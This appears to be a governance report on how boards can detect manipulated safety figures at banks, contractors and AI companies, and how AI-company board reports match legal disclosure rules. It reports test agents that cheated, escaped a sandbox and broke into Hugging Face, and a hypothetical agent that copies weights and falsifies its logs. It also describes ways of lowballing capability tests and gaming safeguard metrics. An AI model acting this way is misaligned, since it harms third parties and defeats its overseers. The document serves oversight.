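This account of what directors knew warrants some caution, because directors supervised it and Tolstedt declined to be interviewed. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) called such reports only nominally "independent." But emails and a later criminal case support the story of the deleted figure. In 2023 Tolstedt pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination. The Justice Department said she had helped prepare a May 2015 memo for the risk committee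 that left out the dismissal statistics.

Wells Fargo's directors could have worked out more than they did. They say they first learned in September 2016 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people since 2011. But by July 2016, the board's audit committee had received correct dismissal figures for 2014 (1,327), 2015 (960) and the first five months of 2016 (483), which total 2,770, more than half of the 5,300. The bank's report concedes that directors should have insisted on more detailed plans, with numbers to track them.

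### Injuries that nobody records

An injury rate can fall because hurt workers don't report their injuries or because someone leaves injuries out of the records. In 2013 a federal court in Tennessee sentenced Walter Cardin, a safety manager at the construction contractor Shaw Group, to six and a half years in prison. The evidence at trial covered over 80 injuries that Cardin had not properly recorded, including broken bones and torn ligaments. Shaw worked at nuclear plants owned by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that paid bonuses for low injury rates. According to the Justice Department, Shaw received more than $2.5 million in bonuses based on the reported rates.

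Fraud of this kind is probably rare, but ordinary under-reporting seems common. Probst, Brubaker and Barsotti (2008) surveyed 1,390 employees of 38 contractors at a large construction site and compared their answers with the companies' official injury logs. The logs were missing 47% of the injuries they should have included at companies where employees thought management took safety seriously, and 81% at companies with a poor safety climate. At these rates, if two companies each had 100 injuries, the one with the poor safety climate would report 19 and the other 53, and a board comparing the reports would wrongly conclude that the first company was safer.

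It is less clear how much of this the bonuses cause. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, found that more than a third of the health practitioners it surveyed had faced pressure to give insufficient treatment so that an employer could avoid recording an injury. But when the office reviewed research on safety incentive programs in 2012, it found only two studies of their effect on reporting, and neither found any effect. Experts still told the office that rewards for low injury rates could discourage reporting.

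### The same practices at AI companies

There is no publicly proven case of an AI company giving its directors a manipulated safety figure. The closest is Helen Toner's statement that Sam Altman gave OpenAI's board inaccurate information about safety processes. Several related practices are on record, though.

**Selective benchmarks.** In April 2025 Meta advertised its Llama 4 Maverick model by citing its high rank on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two answers. Meta had entered an experimental version, tuned for conversation, that differed from the model it released. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch. The ranking measures what people like and has little to do with danger, but a company could choose among safety tests in the same way.

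A company can make a model look less capable without falsifying any number by running a test several times and reporting only the lowest score. Suppose the model's true success rate on a hacking test is 15%, and the company runs 100 tasks on each of five occasions. Scores vary by chance, and the lowest of the five will typically be about 11%.

**Rushed evaluations.** The Washington Post reported in 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week and had invited staff to the launch party before the tests were done. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave testers days with a new model, down from months. OpenAI said it had become more efficient, partly through automated tests. That may be true, but fewer days usually mean fewer attempts to draw out a model's best performance.

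A company can meet a threshold by changing its definition. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its definition of a security standard about a week before it announced that it was applying that standard. Under the new wording, the company no longer had to withstand theft by employees who already had access to systems that process the weights. It also reworded its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. None of this shows bad intent, and Anthropic announces such edits in a public change log, where a director can see that the security standard the company met was different from the one it had in April 2025.

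**Discouraged reports.** In 2024 Vox revealed that, under OpenAI's exit papers, departing employees could lose stock they had already earned if they criticized the company. OpenAI dropped the terms. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said he received a formal warning for sharing a memo about weak security with board members. OpenAI denied that raising such concerns led to his later dismissal.

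Managers could plausibly manipulate figures by putting too little effort into testing or by reclassifying incidents, but nobody has documented a deliberate case. Weak testing is especially tempting because a manager who wants a low score on a dangerous-capability test only has to approve a small budget, which looks exactly like thrift or an honest mistake. A manager could also relabel an agent's entry into an outsider's system as a "test artifact" and move it from Tier 2 to Tier 3, where directors would see it only in a monthly count.

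| Practice | On record at AI companies? | What a director can ask for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selective benchmarks | Yes, in public rankings | A list of every test run, including those left out |
| Rushed evaluations | Yes, in press reports | Days the testers asked for, and days they got |
| Moved or renamed thresholds | Yes; motive unclear | Old and new wording on one page, with the model's status under each |
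| Discouraged reports | Yes, in exit papers | An anonymous staff survey on whether people report what they see |
| Weak testing effort | Plausible | Staff hours and computing budget next to those for the previous model |
| Reclassified incidents | Plausible | Two outsiders classify 20 random incidents without seeing the company's label |

### Which remedies would have worked

**Frozen definitions.** A rule against unannounced changes to how an indicator is calculated would have helped JPMorgan most. When a company makes such a change, it should report the old and new figures together for at least two quarters, and the board's limit should apply to the old figure until directors set a new limit. A change log can record who asked for each change, when, and whether they had already seen the results. JPMorgan's board adopted something similar after the loss. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013)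 lists more systematic reports to directors on approving risk models, setting major limits and responding to breaches.

AI tests go out of date within months, so most of the changes in an AI company's log will be legitimate, and directors may stop reading it. The company can sort the changes by how much each one moved a figure, so that a change that halves a figure appears at the top.

At Wells Fargo, the committee received an answer to a different question from the one it had asked. A log of changes to definitions would not have helped, because nobody changed a definition. A director can guard against this by writing the question down and checking that the answer covers the same events, period and part of the company.

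**Paired indicators.** A company can report each figure next to a second one that should get worse if someone games the first. Wells Fargo tried this by tracking the share of new accounts that customers funded, since people rarely put money into an account they didn't want. Some employees then moved customers' money from existing accounts into the new ones. The bank's head in Arizona told a district manager to stay above the 87.5% guideline and warned about the "opportunity costs" of aiming for 100%. At JPMorgan, the second measure was nearly right, but a manager ignored it. The second indicator should therefore come from people with no stake in the first, carry no target, and reach directors even when management thinks it is wrong.

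Companies should avoid tying bonuses to a single safety figure, but this helps less than one might expect. Wells Fargo employees who broke the rules blamed pressure from managers more often than bonuses. The bank dropped its product sales goals and based its new incentives on customer service. Many employees at an AI company own stock, so they gain from a quick release regardless of how their bonuses are set. A board could at least tie part of an executive's pay to whether outside reviewers find the risk reports accurate.

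**Access to directors.** At Wells Fargo, the head of internal investigations had the correct numbers before the May 2015 meeting, and ten minutes alone with the risk committee would probably have been enough to pass them on. Private meetings like this should be routine, because an employee who asks for a special one has to accuse a boss first. JPMorgan's board decided that its risk committee must approve the hiring or firing of the chief risk officer.

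**Internal audit.** Wells Fargo's auditors thought their job was to test whether particular controls worked, and they left it to the business to examine the causes of misconduct. JPMorgan's board recommended adding risk experts to its audit staff and auditing the risk department more systematically. The most useful exercise for an AI company might be a small one in which the board committee picks one figure from the last report each quarter and the auditors recalculate it from the raw records, without help from the team that produced it.

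### Who may audit an AI company

Outside experts do not always do better. In 2013 the consulting firm McKinsey gave Wells Fargo a 402-page report on its risk management that mentioned the need to manage risks from sales but did not describe what was going wrong. After the London Whale loss, a review by JPMorgan's board concluded that its practices had not fallen below the standard required of directors. Fortune (2013) quoted a critic, Pitt, who thought that hiring outside law firms did not make such reviews less biased as long as JPMorgan employees directed them.

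Under the White House accord, six AI companies have promised to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could have its safeguards audited by the firm that designed them, or agree on a scope that leaves out the worst risks and then advertise a favorable result. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the auditors' work. Another auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), adding that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

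Both have a financial stake. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, and strict accreditation rules would send business to firms like it. Such rules could also shut out research groups such as METR, which has no long history as an auditor but found weaknesses in Anthropic's reports that a general audit firm might well have missed. Desai acknowledges that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that neither group is automatically qualified to assess everything. A joint team seems best for now, with the evaluators testing the model and the assurance professionals checking records and controls.

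The auditors are right about the gap, whatever their motives. It will be harder to close after the deadline, because by then six companies will have signed contracts on terms of their own.

Who picks and pays the auditor may matter more than accreditation. The best evidence comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each plant normally chose and paid the firm that measured its pollution. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to half of the plants, paid them from a common fund, and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the legal limit, and the plants cut their pollution.

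An AI company's safeguards are harder to re-measure than chimney smoke, so the effect might be smaller. Still, the six companies could pay into a common fund that assigns their auditors. If they don't, each board committee should hire the auditor, agree on the scope and receive the first draft directly, without going through management. The committee should reject any firm that helped build the controls or earns much of its income from the company.

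### Tracing a figure that halved overnight

At a fictional AI company, the share of staged attacks that get past the safeguards fell from 8% in August to 4% in September. The board's limit is 5%, and management hopes to release a new model in October. The September page credits "continued improvements to our filters."

A director asks the testers to run September's safeguards on August's attacks and to score the results by August's rules. The answer is 7.2%. The director then asks them to introduce the other changes one at a time:

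| Step | Attacks that got past | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August's report | 40 of 500 | 8.0% |
| Use September's safeguards, with everything else as in August | 36 of 500 | 7.2% |
| Stop counting answers that were only partly useful to an attacker | 30 of 500 | 6.0% |
| Remove 100 attacks as outdated | 15 of 400 | 3.75% |
| Add 200 new attacks | 24 of 600 | 4.0% |

Better filters account for 0.8 of the four percentage points, a fifth of the improvement, and the removal of old attacks accounts for more than half. Changing the order of the steps would somewhat alter the later figures but not the 7.2%.

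The head of testing explains that the attacks removed as outdated relied on a file-upload feature that the company has withdrawn. This is true of 60 of them, but the other 40 would still work. The removed attacks had also succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 3.75% for those that stayed, as one would expect if somebody had removed them because they succeeded more often.

According to the change log, the team stopped counting partly useful answers on September 12, one day after a first run gave a result of about 7%. The new rule may be justified, but a team that has just seen a bad result is in a poor position to argue for it. Reviewers of real conversations found 11 harmful answers in August and 12 in September, so their separate count is no evidence that the safeguards had become twice as good.

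The director accepts the removal of the 60 attacks that no longer work. Six of them had succeeded under August's rules, which leaves 30 successes in 440 attacks, or 6.8%. The September page should show the 6.8% against the 5% limit, and the 4.0% next to it as the first result of a new test for which the board has not yet set a limit.

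## Matching board reports to legally required disclosures

As of December 2026, a large American developer that sells in Europe has to keep its board reports consistent with its disclosures under state frontier AI laws, the EU's AI Act and federal securities law. These laws require some of the same facts, but at different times and for different readers. If a company told a regulator that 4.0% of staged attacks got past its safeguards while its directors saw a corrected figure of 6.8%, it could be penalized for a misleading statement, and the board report would be evidence against it.

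### California's SB 53

California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations and places most duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. The law covers catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The model must contribute by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

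A large developer has to produce four kinds of document:

- A public framework describes how the company sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, protects model weights, uses outside evaluators and manages the risks of internal use. The company must follow it, review it every year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days.
- A public transparency report, due by the time a new model is released, summarizes the risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators were involved.
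- A confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the company picks.
- A confidential incident report goes to the same office within 15 days of discovery. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

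The company may redact the public documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Under this law, releasing a model means making it available to a third party. A company could therefore let all its engineers use a new model for months without publishing a transparency report, and the state would learn of this use only through the quarterly summary.

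The act mentions directors only in its section on whistleblowers. Large developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to report catastrophic dangers and violations of the law. At least once a quarter, they must share the reports and the company's responses with officers and directors, but a report doesn't go to any officers or directors it accuses.

The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, about how the company manages it, and about whether a large developer follows its own framework. A statement made in good faith is exempt if it was reasonable at the time. Only the attorney general can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $1 million every eight minutes.

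### What counts as an incident

SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. Theft of model weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The definition also includes harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. Deception by a model counts if the model uses it to get around its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

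Nobody was hurt when agents entered Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare website, so on a plain reading of the legal definition, OpenAI would have had to report these incidents only if the agents had also deceived the company in this way. A board that used the same definition for its own incident reports would have missed both.

The Carnegie Endowment's study of the law, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), came out in November, a year after the law passed. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. It lists work that remains, including ensuring that the government receives enough information on serious incidents. It also recommends that California strengthen the organizations that evaluate models. Contributors to the study have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and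 the California office that receives the reports, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it.

The act seems weaker on verification than on disclosure. California receives reports and its attorney general can sue, but the state has no right to test a model. For now, directors can check more of what management says about a model than the state can.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect January 1, 2027, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act copies much of California's SB 53, including the thresholds, the definition of catastrophic risk and the rules on redaction. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the two states' frameworks and transparency reports identical.

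California and New York have nearly the same requirements for the framework. California requires it to describe how the company "approaches" each topic, while New York State Senate's *S. 8828* requires it to describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each one. A company that writes a single framework should write it to the New York standard.

A company must report a critical safety incident to a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours. That period starts when the company decides that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe one has, so management can't gain time by putting off the decision.

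The New York office must also approve any departure from the quarterly schedule for internal-use summaries. Repeat violations can cost up to $3 million each. Large developers must file a statement of their ownership and contacts every two years. Wiley notes that the office can add reporting requirements and that the law conflicts with the Trump administration's push for a single federal standard, so a board should expect these rules to change.

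### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. Developers can comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the part on safety and security, and Meta refused.

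Signatories to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must send the EU's AI Office two main documents. The first is a framework, due unredacted within five business days of the company approving it. It must set measurable risk tiers and estimate when a model will pass the highest tier the company's models have reached so far. A board that already gets a forecast of how many months remain before a model reaches a threshold has most of this estimate.

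The second is a Model Report, due by the time the model goes on the market. It is much closer to a good board report than anything American law requires. The company has to explain:

- why the risks are acceptable, and under what conditions that would stop being true;
- how it decided to proceed, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- every relevant test result, how hard the testers worked to draw out the model's abilities, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each test; and
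- what each safeguard can't do.

For its most capable models, a company generally updates the report at least every six months. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as it sends a shorter version immediately.

The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm. A signatory has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report.

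The Code also describes risk management roles within the company. A committee of the board oversees risk management. The executives who run research or products own the risks they create, while another executive, who runs neither, monitors them. An internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the system works. The board must also check whether these people have enough money, staff, information and computing power.

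A company that follows this arrangement is presumed to meet the Code's requirement. The committees that six companies promised in the White House accord could do the first of these jobs. In 2024 Anthropic chose its chief science officer to run its scaling policy, which would not have fit this arrangement if he was also the executive monitoring the risks.

### The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

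The EU has already begun to test these rules. On October 14, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the European Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about the summer's agent incidents. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the AI Office sent the requests after finding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

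Bloomberg's sources said formal proceedings could open in December or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quoted a Commission spokesperson on December 6 as saying the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had hit any organizations in the EU.

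The Commission may not have the power to act on these incidents, because the AI Act exempts research and the agents escaped during testing. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers dispute whether the law covers these cases. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the Commission wins that argument, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate, that would be about $2 billion.

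Directors can ask to see the Commission's questions and management's replies before the outcome is known, and compare the replies with what the board heard at the time.

### Securities disclosure and Anthropic's prospectus

American securities law requires a company that sells shares to the public to disclose material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. If the registration statement for the sale is materially misleading, buyers can sue the company and its directors. Directors can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement, and careful board reports would help them show this.

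Anthropic's S-1, filed on October 26, 2026, has more than 90 pages of risk disclosures, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. In it, the company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Mowshowitz, who writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, thought the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down the danger "quite a lot." Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complained that it contained little about risks to anyone but investors and called for a second prospectus for the public.

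Chakravorti's complaint is directly relevant to what Anthropic's directors need. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct materially affects. A document about investors' risks covers only the shareholders' financial interests.

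A rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023 requires a listed company to disclose a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that the incident is material, and the company can't unreasonably delay that decision. In 2025, banking groups asked the SEC to repeal the rule, so a board should have its lawyers confirm the current version. The rule covers threats to the company's own systems and information, so it would probably apply to the theft of model weights but might not apply if the company's AI agent attacked someone else's website.

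### Where each board field appears

| Board report field | California and New York | EU Code | US securities filings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk limits and thresholds | Public framework; yearly review, changes within 30 days | Framework to the AI Office within 5 business days of approval | Public, if material |
| Capability test results | Public summary by release | All relevant results to the AI Office by market launch | Public, if material |
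| Safeguards and their gaps | Public framework, and a summary by release | Description and limitations to the AI Office by launch | Public, if material |
| Outside evaluations | Extent of involvement, in public, by release | Available reports, or reasons for having none, to the AI Office by launch | Public, if material |
| Training runs | No separate report | Plans for the next six months, in the Model Report | Public, if material |
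| Internal use | Confidential summary to the state office every three months | Past and expected use, in the Model Report | Public, if material |
| Reasons for a release | No separate report | To the AI Office by launch | Public, if material |
| Serious incidents | Confidential: 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York, 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | To the AI Office in 2 to 15 days, then updates | Public, 4 business days after the company decides that a cybersecurity incident is material |
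| Near misses | None | May require a new Model Report | Rarely material |
| Staff concerns | In California, to officers and directors every quarter | None | Public, if material |
| What the company may leave out | In public documents, trade secrets and details that threaten cybersecurity, public safety or national security | From the Model Report, only what national security law forbids it to send; more from public summaries | Immaterial facts, and technical details that would hinder the response to an incident |

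Several useful parts of a board report have no clear counterpart in any column. No regime requires a trend over several quarters, a record of dissent, or a list of safety team requests that management refused.

### One incident and its deadlines

Suppose a company has listed its shares in New York, has signed the EU Code, and sells its model Juniper in both places. At 10 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, staff notice that an agent's logs don't match the network's records. At 4 p.m. on Tuesday, investigators conclude that the agent copied Juniper's weights to a rented computer and altered its logs to hide the copying. The deception is a critical safety incident in both states if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk, and the investigators think it does.

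| Deadline in 2027 | What is due | Recipient | How the date is set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tuesday, March 2, 10 a.m. | Notice of the mismatch | Board committee | 24 hours after the alert |
| Tuesday, March 2 | Phone call about the weights | Board committee | Same day |
| Wednesday, March 3, 4 p.m. | Written notice | Board committee | 24 hours |
| Wednesday, March 3, 4 p.m. | Warning, only if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, in both states |
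| Friday, March 5, 4 p.m. | Incident report | New York's office | 72 hours |
| Sunday, March 7 | First report | EU AI Office | 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
| Wednesday, March 10 | Public filing | SEC and investors | 4 business days after the company decides, on March 4, that the incident is material |
| Wednesday, March 17 | Incident report | California's office | 15 days |
| Monday, March 22 | Updated Model Report | EU AI Office | 5 business days after the company approves it on March 15 |
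| Wednesday, March 31 | Summary of the new assessment of internal use | Both state offices | End of the quarter |
| Friday, April 2 | Second report | EU AI Office | 4 weeks after the first, which the company filed early, on March 5 |
| Monday, April 19 | Revised framework | EU AI Office | 5 business days after the company approves it on April 12 |
| Wednesday, May 12 | Revised framework, with reasons | Public | 30 days after the change |
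| Tuesday, June 15 | Final report | EU AI Office | 60 days after the company resolves the incident on April 16 |

If the company used all the time allowed, investors would hear about the copied weights a week before California's emergency office. Sending California the New York report on the same day would be more sensible.

The New York deadline could also fall earlier than the table shows. If Monday's mismatch already gave staff reason to believe that the agent was deceiving them, the 72 hours would end at 10 a.m. on Thursday. The company therefore needs a dated record of who knew what and when. It can use this record to write the board's first notice and then the later filings. Both states accept amended reports, so the company can correct an early mistake.

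If a human thief had copied the weights and nobody had been hurt, neither state would have required an incident report. The EU's five-day deadline would still have applied, and so would the SEC's own deadline if the theft was material.

### Whether to use one set of evidence

A company could draw its board reports and legal filings from the same evidence, so the people who run the tests would have to answer each question only once. The laws make this fairly easy, since both states accept a transparency report that is part of a longer document, and the EU lets a company refer to reports it has already sent. A shared source also makes contradictions less likely, because a correction to a figure reaches every document that uses it.

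Matching board reports to legally required disclosures risks having lawyers write the board's reports. People who write filings have reason to mention every risk and to admit as little as possible about each one. Anthropic's 69,800 words on risks to investors would take almost five hours to read at 240 words a minute, which is longer than directors reportedly spend on everything they get before a meeting.

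Matching board reports to legal disclosures could also limit what directors see to what the law requires. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles and found only partial or vague alignment with them. It calls the law foundational but limited. A board report built from SB 53 would have no field for near misses or for stolen model weights that had not yet hurt anyone.

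Fear of litigation may also make board reports less candid. Shareholders of a Delaware company can ask to inspect its records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. A 2025 amendment narrowed this right mostly to formal documents, which include board minutes and many board papers. A frank page about a weak safeguard could therefore be among the first things a plaintiff reads, so a cautious lawyer might advise management to leave it out.

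That advice is shortsighted. Blue Bell's directors were in trouble because their minutes didn't mention the listeria tests. Records of what the safety committee did after the door plug blew out helped Boeing's directors. A document that shows directors asking about a problem and ordering a repair is usually better for them than no record, though it may be worse for the company if the repair never happened.

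The best arrangement is for the board report and the legal filings to take every figure from the same source but be written separately. The safety staff would write the board report first, and the lawyers would then write the filings. The lawyers could correct factual errors in the board report but not soften it.

### What legal privilege protects

Attorney-client privilege lets a company refuse to hand over confidential communications with its lawyers if their purpose was to get legal advice. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. Neither rule protects the underlying facts, so if a monitor caught 88% of planted violations, a court can make the company disclose that figure even if a lawyer's memo discusses it.

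Some companies try to keep an investigation's findings confidential by having a law firm hire the investigators. Capital One did this after a data breach in 2019, but a federal court ordered it to give the investigators' report to customers who were suing, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons anyway. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators. Whether or not it is marked "privileged", a routine board risk report has an even weaker claim to protection, because its main purpose is to help directors run the company.

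Sending a privileged document to a regulator usually waives the privilege against other parties too. Delaware courts can let shareholders see privileged documents for good cause, as they did in 2014 with Walmart's records of a bribery investigation. In EU competition cases, the Commission can read advice from a company's in-house lawyers, and a developer would be wise to assume it could do so in an AI investigation.

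A company should put the facts in the board report and the legal advice in a separate memo. The report could state that testers copied a model's weights on October 6 and that staff didn't notice. Counsel's opinion on whether this broke the law would go in the memo, which fewer people would receive.

### When a board paper contradicts a filing

A public document can be shorter than the board's version, but it becomes a problem if a reader would reach a different conclusion from it. Suppose the directors of Juniper's developer approve an exception in June because its internal monitors are catching 88% of planted violations and the framework requires 90%. In July, the company writes on its website that its internal monitoring "meets the standards in our framework." That statement is false, and the company would struggle to claim good faith because the decision record shows that management and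 the board knew about the shortfall.

A company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google found that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. According to a shareholder lawsuit, an internal memo warned executives that disclosure would attract regulators. Google's parent company, Alphabet, stated in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court let the suit go ahead in 2021, reasoning that investors could be misled when a risk that had already occurred was presented as hypothetical. Alphabet settled in 2024 for $350 million. Before an AI company warns that its agents "could" enter other people's systems, it should check whether this has already happened.

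Before each filing, someone who didn't draft it should compare it with the latest board report. Numbers are easy to compare, but it takes more care to notice differences in wording, such as a risk described as "plausibly above our limit" to the board and "below our limit" to the public.

If a board report conflicts with a legally required disclosure, the company has to find out which is right. It should correct a wrong disclosure promptly and tell the directors. It must never edit the old board report to match, since altering a record to obstruct a federal investigation can bring up to 20 years in prison. It can place a dated correction next to the original. If the board report was wrong, the directors may have approved a release because of a false figure, and they should vote again.

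## Responding when a limit is crossed

Accurate figures reduce risk only if the people who read them act on them. On Saturday, June 27, 2026, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. The staff on duty traced it to agents taking a hacking test and advised that the test could continue. Two weeks later, agents in the company's hacking tests broke into Hugging Face.

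### The Hugging Face incident

The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that agents rarely gave up even when a task looked impossible. They were supposed to work alone and offline, but they left notes for one another in a system that stored software packages, used it to reach the internet, and looked for answers. Between July 11 and 13, they ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report.

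OpenAI had several chances to notice what was happening:

| Date | Sign of trouble | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the board or understand its significance |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert | Staff let the test continue |
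| July 5 | Agents had taken control of the package system, which had crashed | Staff took it offline and repaired it. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet on July 8 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | Another monitoring alert | OpenAI investigated and found on July 20 that its own agents were responsible |

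The detail about July 17 comes from Fortune (2026). Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) adds that agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site itself as early as May.

OpenAI came closest to preventing the break-in on July 5. It fixed the weaknesses it had found but restarted the tests before its leaders understood that the agents were working together. Restarting therefore needs at least as much evidence as stopping.

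June 27, July 5 and July 19 all fell on weekends, when the people with authority to stop a test may be hard to reach. A company should hold some of its drills on weekends.

### What staff had warned about

The New York Times reported on September 29 that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about security months before the break-in. According to Duball's summary of the story, company emails showed executives calling for faster model testing, and the tests then went ahead without appropriate security checks.

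OpenAI had published its own account a month earlier, so it wasn't responding to the emails. It blamed the models' training, missing safeguards and "weaknesses in how we responded to and escalated early warning signs." OpenAI concedes in the blog post that some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, but says only that they "could have" in the technical report from the same day.

Both accounts may be right. Pressure for speed might help explain why the tests resumed so soon after July 5, but neither account establishes that. Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the technical report contained essentially none of the employees' reasoning. Outsiders still don't know why the staff on duty let the test continue.

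### Which report would have reached the directors

If the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board, the directors almost certainly didn't either. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the break-in, it said it was regularly briefing its Safety and Security Committee on the new controls but mentioned no earlier briefing.

With a monthly count of near misses, directors could have learned of the May sightings by June 5, five weeks before the break-in. That assumes the team reported them, and it may have considered them an odd research result. The June 27 alert was a better opportunity because the security team already had a record of it. Under a 24-hour rule, the committee would have heard about it by June 28.

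The concerns in the Times story were objections to how the company was working, and no indicator would have detected them. They belonged in a list of refused requests, a written dissent or the safety officer's free-text page. If the safety officer had left them out, staff would have needed their own way to reach the board.

The directors might still have let the test continue, since specialists had looked at the same alert and seen no reason to stop, but someone would have had to explain to them in writing why it was still running.

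### A response ladder

A response ladder is a table of what must happen at each level of alarm. The board approves it in advance. The hours below are suggestions.

| Level | When it applies | Who must hear, and how soon | What pauses automatically | Who may grant an exception, and for how long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amber | An indicator reaches its alert level | Accountable executive and safety officer within 4 hours; board committee within 24 | New runs, users and permissions; the activity itself if nobody can explain the alert within 4 hours | Accountable executive, if the safety officer agrees in writing; 7 days |
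| Red | The company has crossed a risk limit or can't rule it out | The same two people within an hour; committee by phone the same day and in writing within 24 hours | The affected run, test or deployment | Board committee; 30 days |
| Emergency | An agent is inside an outsider's system, or someone is copying model weights | The same two people within 30 minutes; committee chair within 2 hours | Everything that uses the same model or the same systems | Nobody; the full board approves any restart |

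METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists commitments to halt development if a model becomes dangerous before the right safeguards are ready. Those commitments depend on what the model can do, so an agent that escapes from a test might not trigger one. The ladder of responses therefore also has to cover such incidents.

When the people on duty don't know what an alert means, they should first pause the activity. OpenAI now has a similar rule for its most severe alerts, under which staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On June 27 the responders had already confirmed that the activity was real, so this rule would probably have stopped the test if the company had classed the alert as severe.

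False alarms under such a rule would cause unnecessary pauses, but the time lost is easy to overestimate. Ten two-hour pauses a month would take up 20 hours, or less than 3% of the month.

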